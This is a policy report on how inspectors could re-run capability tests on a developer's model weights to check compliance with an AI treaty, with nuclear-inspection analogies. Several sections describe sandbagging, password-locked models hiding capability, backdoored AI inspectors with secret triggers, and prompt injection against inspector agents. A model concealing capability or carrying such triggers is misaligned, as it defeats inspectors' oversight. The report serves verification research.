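# Re-running Capability Evaluations on a Developer's Weights to Verify an AI Treaty

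## What an inspector would check by re-running a capability test

One way for governments to check compliance with a treaty limiting advanced artificial intelligence is to test the models. A developer (a company or a state project) would test its model and declare the score, and an inspector with access to the model would then repeat the test. Technical papers often call the developer the Prover and the inspector the Verifier. If the two scores agree, that is some evidence that the declaration is honest. The strength of that evidence depends on exactly what the developer claimed and whether it stood to gain from making the model look weaker than it is.

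### The parts of a capability test

An AI model consists of its weights and the code that runs them. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with both the weights and the code can run the model without the developer's help and train it further. An inspector who tests the model through a website or a paid service can verify less, because the developer controls which model responds and what input it receives.

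A capability evaluation consists of a set of tasks, a method for running the model on them and a scoring rule. The method can change the score substantially. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. For longer work, engineers surround it with software called a scaffold, or harness, which supplies instructions, lets the model run programs, stores its notes and sets how many times it may try a task. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a programming task in a single attempt. With the same weights, a scaffold that allows five independent attempts and can recognise a working solution raises the chance of passing to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

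Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability. It can involve better prompts, a better scaffold, more time and computing power, or further training on similar tasks. It has no natural stopping point, so a tester who stops after a month can only guess what a second month would add. A score therefore means little without the test conditions, and a result declared under a treaty would have to include both.

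### Why cap capability as well as computing power

Much of the published work on verifying AI agreements concerns computing power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to catch a state that cheats, including satellite images, customs records and visits to data centres. All ten are meant to find unauthorised training runs or data centres, and none involves testing a finished model. Computing has the great advantage of leaving physical traces, since chips cross borders and data centres draw power and give off heat. Drafters can also state the limit as one number, the floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) that a training run may use. Training the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ operations.

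Computing power is a stand-in for what governments are worried about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a computing limit in much of its analysis, but describes the size of a pre-training run (the first and usually largest stage of training) as only "sometimes a proxy for risk". It lists better algorithms and training spread over many sites among the core difficulties of verification, and adds that agreements may one day have to cover the later stages of training and the running of finished models. A developer that finds a more efficient training method could stay within a computing limit and still produce a model far stronger than the drafters expected.

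A cap on measured capability addresses the worry more directly than a computing limit does. One reason Scher and Thiergart give for states to test each other's models is to make sure that capabilities are advancing slowly. But inspectors can count chips before a training run starts, whereas they cannot test a model until it exists. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage, and by that standard a test on finished weights comes late. A capability cap therefore seems better suited to supplementing a computing limit than replacing it.

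Measurement is harder too. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared inspection arrangements across 33 arms-control treaties in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* and concluded that inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present. With a numerical cap, diplomats and their advisers make part of that judgement by deciding once which score is too high, and the inspector compares the test result with that limit. This works only as long as higher scores still indicate greater danger.

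### An invented example

This report uses the numbers from the following invented example throughout. Two states worry that AI models could speed up the development of even stronger models, so they agree to test models on 200 tasks taken from AI research. Each task is scored pass or fail. In one task, the model receives a slow training program and passes if it halves the running time with no loss of accuracy. Under the treaty, a model may pass at most 40% of the tasks, or 80.

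A developer declares that its model passed 62 of 200 tasks, or 31%. It gives the inspector access to the weights and the scaffold, and states the time limit and the number of attempts allowed. The inspector runs all 200 tasks under those conditions and counts 70 passes, or 35%.

Both results are under the cap, and they differ by eight tasks. The difference could be innocent, because a model's output is usually partly random and the same weights can pass a task one day and fail it the next. Small differences in software can also shift a score. But the developer may instead have run the suite several times and declared the lowest result. To tell these explanations apart, an inspector would first need to work out how large a gap chance alone would produce.

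### Three claims behind one number

The developer that declares 31% could be making any of three claims:

- The score claim: "we obtained this score."
- The cap claim: "the model stays under the cap when tested by the agreed procedure."
- The inability claim: "the model cannot do this, however it is tested."

A re-run is best suited to checking the score claim, which concerns one past test under stated conditions. If the inspector repeats those conditions and gets close to 62 passes, the model does produce the declared score. This doesn't prove that the developer ran its own test, but a treaty body has little reason to care about that.

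An inspector has good reason to check that the weights are the right ones. Scher and Thiergart list three main difficulties in testing another country's models: making sure the correct model is being tested, keeping the process secure for both parties, and making the evaluation effective. A developer could submit a weak model for inspection and use a stronger one at home. The re-run would then confirm the weak model's declared score but leave the stronger model untested.

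The cap claim is broader because it covers every test that anyone might run by the agreed procedure, and the inspector has seen only one or two of them. A result of 70 passes is ten below the cap, which gives some assurance that other runs would also stay under it, but a result of 78 gives almost none. The inspector can reduce this doubt by running the suite again, which takes money and time but no new methods.

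The cap claim, however, describes only how the model behaves in the agreed test, so a developer can satisfy it by training a capable model to fail the agreed tasks. The developer would be telling the truth and complying with the letter of the treaty while holding the kind of model the treaty was meant to prevent.

Governments presumably want something close to the inability claim, which is the claim a re-run supports least. Because it covers all scaffolds, budgets and further training, including methods not yet invented, no number of failures can prove it, though one success would refute it. Copying the original test exactly makes a re-run good evidence for the score claim but poor evidence for the inability claim, because it also copies the test's flaws. If the developer's scaffold gets a low score because it cuts off each task after ten minutes, an inspector who keeps the cut-off will get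 the same low score.

Negotiators might settle for something in between, such as a promise that the model stays under the cap against a specified amount of elicitation by skilled people. Even that would depend heavily on the quality of the tests. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged the science of evaluations to be at an early stage and warned that many important properties of AI systems might remain unverifiable even if engineers solved the problems of security and of identifying the model.

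### A developer that wants a low score

A company that sells a model normally wants it to score well, so it pays for a good scaffold, tunes the prompts and allows generous time limits. Sceptics look for inflated scores, caused for example by test answers that leaked into the training data or by picking the best result from many runs. Under a cap, the incentive reverses. The developer could lose its right to use the model if the score is high, so it gains from a clumsy scaffold, a short time limit or a strict reading of the scoring rule. The usual safeguards, such as searching the training data for leaked answers, protect buyers against scores that are too high and will not show that a score is too low.

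A model can also score zero on a hard research task by returning a blank page, but it can pass only if it has the ability or already has the answer. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, even though a high score is fairly strong evidence that it has one.

A developer that wants a low score from a model it can still use needs a way to restore the hidden ability, and an inspector may find the same method. A company that also sells the model cannot easily advertise its research skills to customers while declaring to a treaty body that the model lacks them. A secret state project would not face this constraint, and Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states are the main threat to an agreement.

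A score can be misleadingly low because the testing was weak or because capability is hidden in the weights, and inspectors would have to handle these cases very differently. If the testing was weak, which is called under-elicitation, anyone who tries harder can still draw out the model's ability. Under-elicitation may be deliberate, or the developer may not have made the effort. In the invented example, suppose the declared scaffold never shows the model its own error messages. An inspector who adds that feature might see passes rise from 70 to 95, well over the cap, without changing the weights.

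A better scaffold would not reveal hidden capability. A developer could train its model to fail research tasks unless the input contains a secret phrase. Researchers build such password-locked models to measure how well different methods recover a capability they know is there. With this kind of model, the inspector could replace the scaffold ten times and still count about 70 passes. Recovering the capability would require the phrase or further training that undoes the lock. Concealing capability in a test is called sandbagging, and a model might do it without anyone having trained it to. An honest developer would then unknowingly declare a false score.

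The 35% result could mean that the model is weak, that the test is weak, or that the model's capability is hidden. To tell these apart, an inspector would need the right to change the scaffold, to check for weak testing, and the right to train a copy of the weights, to check for hidden capability. A treaty that only lets the inspector repeat the declared procedure grants neither right.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

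No treaty caps the capability of AI models. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whose analysis came out of an April 2026 research workshop, treat an AI treaty as hypothetical and do not address whether US-China relations would allow one.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*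 (2026).

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods is a much smaller step than giving the other side's inspectors access to one's weights, but two states would need a common procedure before either could re-run the other's tests.

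Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The most concrete result was an agreement, according to Bessent, to keep humans involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit models' capabilities. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation"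 of AI, VOA reported.

It is unconfirmed whether the November dialogue took place. A column by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed on 24 November that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Its photo caption still described the session as due that month. An undated report from Taiwan, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as the 27th. Neither account covers the session itself. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expected the outstanding issues to be tariff cuts and the trade truce.

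## How published treaty designs would carry out the re-run

The plans for a re-run come from research groups rather than governments. Scher and Thiergart list three difficulties. They consider the first two, identifying the model and keeping both sides' secrets (chiefly the developer's weights and the inspector's questions), to be mostly narrow engineering problems. They think both are nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but doubt that existing chips are secure enough for rival states to use. They call the third, making tests effective, "a complex and long-term scientific endeavor".

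In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers would need one to four years to develop a way of proving that a developer trained, tested and deployed the same model. They gave no such estimate for proving that a tester has drawn out a model's full capability, which they noted may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

Almost all the engineering so far has gone into verifying identity and protecting secrecy. Even if it worked perfectly, the inspector in the invented example would not know whether the tasks were good or whether the scaffold was poorly built.

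### Why undeclared models defeat the re-run

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, divide the checking of an AI agreement into four parts:

- 1A: declared training runs and model outputs came about in the way the developer claims.
- 1B: the declared models have the properties that the agreement requires.
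- 2A: known data centres are not doing large amounts of undeclared work.
- 2B: nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, with which to break the rules.

Re-running a capability test is part of 1B. The test can only cover declared models, so the other three checks have to establish that the declaration is accurate and complete.

A state that cheats needs to get past only one check and will normally choose the easiest. Baker and colleagues therefore conclude that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch a false test score 95% of the time but find a hidden data centre only 20% of the time. A state that wants a forbidden model would train it in the hidden data centre, submit a modest model for inspection and face a 20% chance of being caught. Improving the re-run from 95% to 99% would not change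 that chance. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is approximate, because one way of cheating may cost far more than another. A state that cannot afford a secret data centre might try to fake the test score instead, and a better re-run would then help.

The framework also covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips working for months. Further training of a finished model can take much less computing, so a developer could pass inspection with one version and then raise its capability in a run too small for the other checks to detect, unless the treaty also controls which version the developer deploys.

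Finding hidden models would depend heavily on people. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work alongside technical monitoring. They note that large models have many contributors, with Meta listing 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini. An engineer who helped lock a model behind a secret phrase could also report the lock, which repeating the declared test would not reveal. These methods would be less effective if a violator needed only a small, closely watched team, or if AI systems took over much of the engineering. Scher and Thiergart also suggest looking for the economic and military effects of an undeclared model, but they say two uses may be hard to see from outside: cyber operations and AI development, which is the invented treaty's focus.

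### A draft treaty that uses tests differently

A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers testing in its *Article XIII*. The book's authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Thiergart also wrote their report. Under the article, an international agency may require tests of models that developers have trained within the treaty's limits. Agency officials run the tests at the agency's facilities or in monitored computing clusters. The agency chooses the methods and can change them. It may give member states a list of the tests it ran and a summary of the results, but states get no access to each other's models without the owner's permission.

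Under this article, the agency uses the results to help decide whether to revise the thresholds in four other articles, including the one that limits training. If a model trained within those limits is surprisingly capable, the limits were too loose. The article sets no cap on scores.

This would make the inspector's job easier in some ways. A score of 41% would not put anyone in breach, so it would matter little if the true figure were 39%, and the agency could learn a good deal from the trend across several models. The agency would also do the testing itself, so it would have no declared result to confirm. The developer would have less reason to hide capability, but still some, because a high score could lead to tighter limits for everyone, including the developer.

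### One inspection, step by step

A treaty with a cap needs a more exact procedure. Taken together, the published designs suggest this sequence for the invented example:

1. The developer commits to a model. It runs the file of weights through a public mathematical procedure that returns a hash, a short string of perhaps 256 bits that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one or to work backwards from the hash to the weights. The developer hands over the hash, and hashes of the code and scaffold, before it learns which tests the inspector will run.
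2. The developer loads the weights into a secure environment. The machine there computes the hash again, and the inspector compares the two. A mismatch means that these are not the promised weights.
3. The machine runs the 200 tasks under the declared conditions. Both sides have read the program that runs the tasks, although the inspector may keep the questions themselves secret.
4. The machine releases a small signed verdict: 70 passes out of 200, with the hashes of the weights and code that produced it.

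The verdict is small to protect the developer from theft of its weights. A score from 0 to 200 fits in one byte, while a large model's weights can take up about a trillion bytes. If an inspector's test program secretly output pieces of the weights instead of the score, stealing one gigabyte would take a billion inspections. Baker and colleagues add that the agreed program could let the test run the model without letting it read individual weights.

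But the inspector can't learn from a score alone why 130 tasks failed. A ten-minute cut-off may have stopped half of them, which the inspector would see at once in a transcript of the model's work. Transcripts are far larger than scores, though, and a hostile test could hide stolen information in them. Because more secrecy makes the inspection less effective, the treaty would have to set how much information an inspector may take away. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which the inspector gets a fixed amount of information beyond a yes-or-no result.

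Matching the hash once, at the inspection, proves only that the developer brought the model it promised. Scher and Thiergart want the same hash to appear wherever the model is in use, and suggest re-running parts of the training to confirm that the declared run produced those weights. However, a developer that rounds its weights to save memory will fail an exact match, even though the model behaves almost identically. Scher and Thiergart also point out that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. They propose a tamper-resistant record of changes so that a treaty could limit how far the released model may differ from the tested one. Counting changes is a rough guide at best, since a modest amount of further training might remove a lock.

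A password-locked model would pass all these identity checks, because the developer uses the same file that the inspector tested and only adds the secret phrase to the input.

### Three places to run the test

The secure environment could be a feature of the chips, a room that both sides guard, or a set of computers from rival sides that check one another. These options differ mainly in what the two states have to trust.

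A trusted execution environment is the most convenient option for the re-run. The chip encrypts the data it is working on, runs only approved code and signs a statement of what it ran. The developer's weights and the inspector's questions enter encrypted, and neither side can read the other's data. NVIDIA offers this feature as Confidential Computing, and other chip designers have built or announced versions.

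The verdict's reliability then depends entirely on the chip, because someone who extracts its secret signing key could forge a verdict of 62 passes for a model that was never tested. Baker and colleagues describe the record of such hardware as mixed at best. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type, and a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. Engineers usually cannot repair flaws in the hardware itself once the chip has left the factory. The working paper estimates that replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

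The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes confidential computing as a useful extra layer of defence, but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. If the inspection takes place in the developer's data centre, the developer or its government is that administrator. Rivals also have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. China might reasonably hesitate to rely on an American company's signature, as might the United States on Huawei's.

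A jointly secured cluster relies less on trusted chips and more on physical security. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspector's side supplies, protects and operates the computers, and the developer's side controls the room around them. The developer checks what leaves, searches people on the way out, supervises what appears on the screens and may line the room with metal to block radio signals. The main advantage is that inspectors have more freedom to experiment. Scher and Thiergart note that effective evaluation may require training the model further or examining its internal workings, and that inspectors in a mutually trusted data centre could do this without specifying every permitted line of code beforehand.

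In exchange for that freedom, the developer must put its weights on a rival's machines, where a bribed guard could undo the arrangement. Baker and colleagues reply that developers already run this risk in their own data centres. If the model runs well only on the developer's type of chip, the inspector also faces a risk, because a hidden backdoor in the chip could recognise the test and spoil the answers. The working paper suggests converting the developer's code to run on hardware that the inspector trusts and comparing the results. It lists such clusters among the things still to be built.

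In a working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya assumes that rival states will never agree on a chip they both trust. He proposes an audit room inside the developer's data centre, cut off from outside networks, with at least three small clusters that use parts from different suppliers. The developer trusts one cluster, the inspector trusts another and a third party trusts the third. Optical splitters, simple devices made of fused glass fibre, send a copy of every input to all the clusters. Each cluster does the calculation, and the room releases a result only if they agree. Both states receive a copy of the result through a one-way link. The link converts the light signal to electricity and back, and transmits at randomised times, so that nobody can hide a message in flickers or delays.

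The only components that both sides have to inspect are simple optical parts with no computing logic. Cankaya avoids trusted execution environments because they depend on a single supply chain. He points out that researchers have built hidden faults into chips by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding a circuit or altering the layout. He also writes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to make electronics that both sides could trust and got no further than extremely simple chips.

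The draft mainly concerns the monitoring of everyday computing. Devices on the data centre's cables send hashes of the traffic to the inspector, who later picks samples for the audit room to check. This would help show which model is in daily use, and the room could run a capability test as one more program. When the room checks past work, Cankaya hides the developer's claimed answer from the fast but untrusted chips so that they cannot just repeat it. That would not protect a test of whether a model is under a cap, because an untrusted chip could lower the score by making random errors, without access to any answer. The protection has to come from comparing the clusters, which must produce identical outputs from the same weights. This requires careful control of the arithmetic.

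A disagreement stops the verdict and triggers an investigation, but a stray cosmic ray and an attempt to cheat can look the same. A malicious device could also cause failures on purpose to leak information one bit at a time, so the parties would need to agree on how many failures to tolerate. Cankaya would like the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally under 1%, but these are targets for a draft design that he published to attract criticism. Open questions include how to supply power to the room securely.

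### What engineers have built

Working prototypes mostly use trusted execution environments. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the AI company Anthropic tried a joint evaluation with software from the non-profit OpenMined. They ran it in the secure area of an NVIDIA H100 chip and, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. The model was GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion weights, and the questions came from a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing a secret. The exercise showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together, and OpenMined used it to identify which security features were still missing.

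In a 2026 pilot, Google let outside evaluators test a Gemini Flash Lite model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, August 2026). AVERI, an AI auditing institute, went first, using unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed with its own prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report by the organisations involved, identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the hardware as an H100 on Google's cloud.

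This is the most relevant demonstration for a treaty so far, since a company let others test private weights with private questions. But Google was cooperating, and it both owned the model and operated the cloud on which the test ran. The evaluators therefore relied on the hardware to protect the test from the company whose model they were testing, and ANSSI advises against relying on it in that situation. Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and the company has not published its size. The MLCommons prompts come from AILuminate, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. Research tasks like those in the invented treaty would place greater demands on the secure area, which would have to contain the scaffold and every program the model writes and runs, perhaps for hours.

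Isaac and colleagues want to keep the test questions secret mainly so that developers can't use them to inflate their scores. Secrecy is also useful against a developer facing a cap, which could otherwise use the questions to train its model to fail.

Other work tries to give evaluators more than the model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outsiders need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a standard interface that passes on signals from inside the model without revealing the weights, and a controlled exit that limits how much information an evaluator can extract. Its stated targets include suppressed capabilities, which an inspector checking compliance with a cap would most want to find.

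Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested a design of this type on a large model. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that it ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, across eight NVIDIA H200 chips in a secure environment. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform and has an interest in good results. Encryption slowed ordinary use of the model by about 7%. The slowdown rose to about 33% when software was attached to copy out the model's internal activity. Encryption barely slows the chips, but it does slow their link to the main processor. The copying software makes the main processor issue instructions one by one instead of replaying a recorded sequence, so much more traffic crosses that link.

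These percentages understate how much observing a model's internals slows it down, because they compare encrypted with unencrypted runs of the same software. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give raw timings for a second test configuration. It took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use without encryption and 2.168 seconds with both encryption and the observing software, nearly five times as long. An inspection can tolerate this delay because no customers are waiting for responses. The list of permitted operations is a bigger limitation. It includes recording internal activity, altering it, tracing which parts of the model handle an input, and measuring the model's sensitivity to its input, but not further training, which an inspector may need to undo a lock.

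Model size used to be an obstacle, because when Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, the secure mode of the H100 worked on only one chip at a time. The Pour Demain test shows that eight of the newer H200 chips can work together, enough for a model whose weights occupy about 0.75 terabytes when stored at one byte each. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research group FAR.AI's summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current versions of this technology as typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights occupy several terabytes. It also says that they offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and that signed statements from a data centre under an adversary's control are probably insufficient by themselves. *Prem launches Enclave for secure sovereign AI clusters* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Prem AI launched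 a product in July that the company says covers a whole cluster. That claim concerns commercial customers, who seldom face a hostile state with physical access to the machines.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer runs the model on its own machines and produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights gave a certain output. Anyone can check the proof, and it does not reveal the weights. Producing the proof takes a lot of computing, however. Cankaya cites a system called ZKML that needed about an hour on 128 processor cores, and a terabyte of memory, for a model with 81 million weights. A later system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single NVIDIA A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

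If each of the 200 tasks in the invented example took a million tokens, proving the whole re-run at zkLLM's speed would take one chip about two and a half years, or a hundred chips nine days, even for a small model. Checking a random sample would take less computation. If a developer had turned 20 real passes into failures to lower its passes from 90 to 70, proofs for 30 randomly chosen tasks would expose at least one forgery about 97% of the time, with 15% of the computation. The FAR.AI summary reports that researchers have been narrowing the speed gap and that real-time proofs for leading models look increasingly plausible in the coming years.

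Three obstacles would remain even if the proofs took little computation. The proofs work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips round fractions in ways that depend on the order of the calculation. Standard proof systems also require the developer to reveal the model's architecture. Finally, the proof covers only the model's own calculations, not the files, programs and error messages that the scaffold feeds to it, so the inspector would still need some way of knowing that the developer had not tampered with them.

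### Fixed tests, human inspectors and AI inspectors

The re-run also needs a way to decide what to test, and Baker and colleagues compare three options. The simplest is a fixed program, which both sides can read beforehand and which only needs to release a score. But whoever writes it has to foresee every problem, including flaws in the declared scaffold such as a ten-minute cut-off.

A human inspector might notice that many tasks ended while the model was still making progress, allow an hour, and see the count rise to 95. But inspectors may also see and remember a rival's most valuable methods. Baker and colleagues mention limiting the intermediate results that inspectors receive, or even physically isolating volunteers. Limiting results makes inspectors less useful, and isolation may not attract many of the skilled researchers the job requires.

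An AI inspector could in principle read the transcripts, work out why the model failed, design a follow-up test and train a copy of the weights. Afterwards the parties could wipe the inspector's memory and release only the verdict. Scher and Thiergart imagine that rivals might jointly build an "evaluations bot" for this purpose, because the rivals may never trust a foreign government's human staff.

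But they would have to trust the AI inspector, which raises the treaty's central problem again. Whoever trains the inspector could train it to judge certain models leniently, or to hide stolen information in its report, whenever its input contains a secret phrase. To rule this out, the other side would have to test the inspector for concealed behaviour. The two sides could reduce their reliance on a single inspector by each bringing their own and releasing a finding only when the inspectors agree, much as Cankaya's design does with computers. But a developer's own inspector could then block an unwelcome finding by disagreeing, so a disagreement would have to trigger further inquiry.

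Restricting the inspector's answers helps limit leaks. Cankaya cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and may reply only with true, false, unsure or error. Each reply carries at most two bits, so a thousand questions would release at most 2,000 bits. Agentic Witnessing relies on trusted execution environments and lists prompt injection as a threat, where text in the files contains instructions for the AI reading them. A capability test gives such instructions an especially direct route to the inspector, because it has to read what the suspect model writes.

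It is harder to establish that an AI inspector would be competent. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues found it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for the work. Hausenloy and Li's demonstration of an inspector agent, in Cankaya's draft, had a version of Anthropic's Claude read measurements such as power use and temperature, then judge whether a data centre was training or running a model and how large the model was. That task involves sorting readings into a few known categories. Getting an unfamiliar and possibly locked model to do its best research is more open-ended, and nobody can give the inspector the right answer to check its result against.

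To draw out a model's skill at AI research, an AI inspector would probably need to be good at AI research itself, perhaps good enough to exceed the invented treaty's 40% cap. If so, the parties would have to exempt the inspector from the cap and guard its weights at least as carefully as those of the models it examines.

An unreliable AI inspector could still help show that a model is more capable than it first appeared. If the inspector finds a scaffold or a bit of further training that takes the model from 70 passes to 95, the scoring program can confirm each pass, so it hardly matters how the inspector found the method. The parties would only have to make sure that the model did the work itself, since a clever inspector could give it the solutions. But if the count is still 70 after the inspector has tried for a week, the parties can't tell from the signed verdict whether the model is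 weak or the inspector is.

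## How arms-control inspectors check a declared measurement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspection agency, has carried out field inspections since 1962. States under inspection declare how much uranium and plutonium their plants hold, and the agency measures some of it again. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union also measured each other's underground nuclear explosions to check them against a treaty limit. They argued about the results for more than a decade, largely because of an error in the measuring method.

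### Measuring the operator's uranium again

A plant operator lists its containers and the amount of nuclear material in each. Inspectors choose some of them at random, measure the contents independently and compare the results with the list. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) calls the gap the operator–inspector difference and expresses it as a share of the declared value:

(declared value − inspector's value) ÷ declared value

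If the operator declares 20.0 kg and the inspector finds 19.8 kg, the difference is 1%. The agency asks whether measurement error could explain it. If not, someone may have removed material without changing the records, so the agency investigates.

To answer that question, the agency has to know how large the errors usually are. It estimates this from pairs of operator and inspector measurements collected over many inspections, separately for each facility, type of material and measuring method. Random errors fall on both sides of the true value, so averaging repeated measurements reduces their effect. Averaging doesn't reduce a systematic error, such as that of a scale that always reads 1% heavy. Inspectors can estimate a systematic error by measuring a standard, an object whose true value they know, and they may also check the calibration of the operator's instruments.

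Before running the statistical test, the agency chooses its false-alarm probability, the chance of concluding that material is missing when none is. It generally sets this at a small value such as 1%. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. If each involved one such test at 1%, honest states would set off about 30 alarms a year. A more lenient test would reduce that number but also miss more real thefts.

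Detecting a theft takes two steps: the inspectors have to pick a container that someone has tampered with, and their measurement has to reveal the shortfall. For the first step the agency uses an approximate formula for the number of containers to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers in the store, D is the smallest number a thief would have to empty to obtain the amount of concern, and β is the acceptable chance that inspectors miss every emptied container. If a store holds 200 containers of 2 kg each and the amount of concern is 8 kg, a thief would have to empty four. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of them, inspectors must measure 88 containers. For a 50% chance they need 32, and for a 20% chance 11. The agency commonly plans for these three probabilities, which it calls high, medium and low.

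The thief could instead take 40 g from every container. Every container would then be short, but only by 2%, which a crude instrument might miss. The agency therefore divides its sample among several methods and keeps the most precise measurements to a minimum. The real chance of detection can be lower than the planned 90%, because the formula assumes that every measurement is accurate enough to reveal a shortfall. An advisory group proposed the numerical goals behind such plans in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

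The same arithmetic works for the invented AI treaty. The developer declared 62 passes and the inspector counted 70, so the difference is −13%. Cheating would make the difference negative here, because a developer under a cap gains by declaring too little, whereas an operator hiding a theft declares too much. The sampling formula also applies, for example to deciding how many tasks to spot-check with zero-knowledge proofs. But a treaty body would start without the IAEA's long record of paired measurements, so it could not look up whether −13% is ordinary. A failed task would also be weaker evidence of cheating than an empty container is of theft, because the failure may be due to chance.

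The agency also has ways to stop operators from staging an inspection. At some fuel plants, operators file their records almost as events happen, and inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates. The operator has therefore committed to its records before it knows what the inspectors will check, much as a developer would by handing over a hash of its weights. Inspectors may also visit several plants at once, so that operators cannot move material between plants to have it counted twice. A developer could similarly show inspectors the same weak model at several data centres.

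Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the agency's tools and looked for AI counterparts. She stresses that the agency compares its measurements with what states report and with open sources such as trade news and scientific papers. Her counterpart to the operator's inventory is a list of the hardware in a data centre. Checking this list is closer to counting containers than to scoring a model. She also notes that there are no formal standards yet for verifying AI development, and considers them necessary for verification to work.

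### A limit of 150 kilotons

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to a yield (the energy released) of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The threshold was a political choice, as an AI cap would be, because distant seismic stations could also have monitored the two lower limits that US officials proposed. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification* that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary insisted on it.

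Those stations could easily detect an explosion of that size, but measuring it was harder. Seismologists began with the P wave, the compression wave that arrives first, and calculated a magnitude:

m = log(A/T) + C

A is the height of the largest swing in the first few seconds, T is the duration of one cycle of the wave, and C corrects for distance. They averaged the magnitudes from many stations and converted the result into a yield, q, with a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

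m = a + b × log q + bias correction

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in the estimated yield. The United States kept its values of a and b secret, but if b was 0.8, then at a site where signals were 0.3 magnitude units stronger than expected, inspectors would estimate every explosion at about 2.4 times its true yield.

Geology produced this kind of error. The Americans had fitted their formula to their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the wave. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same explosion sends out a stronger signal. An American test in Alaska had exposed the problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an explosion with an announced yield of 80 kilotons.

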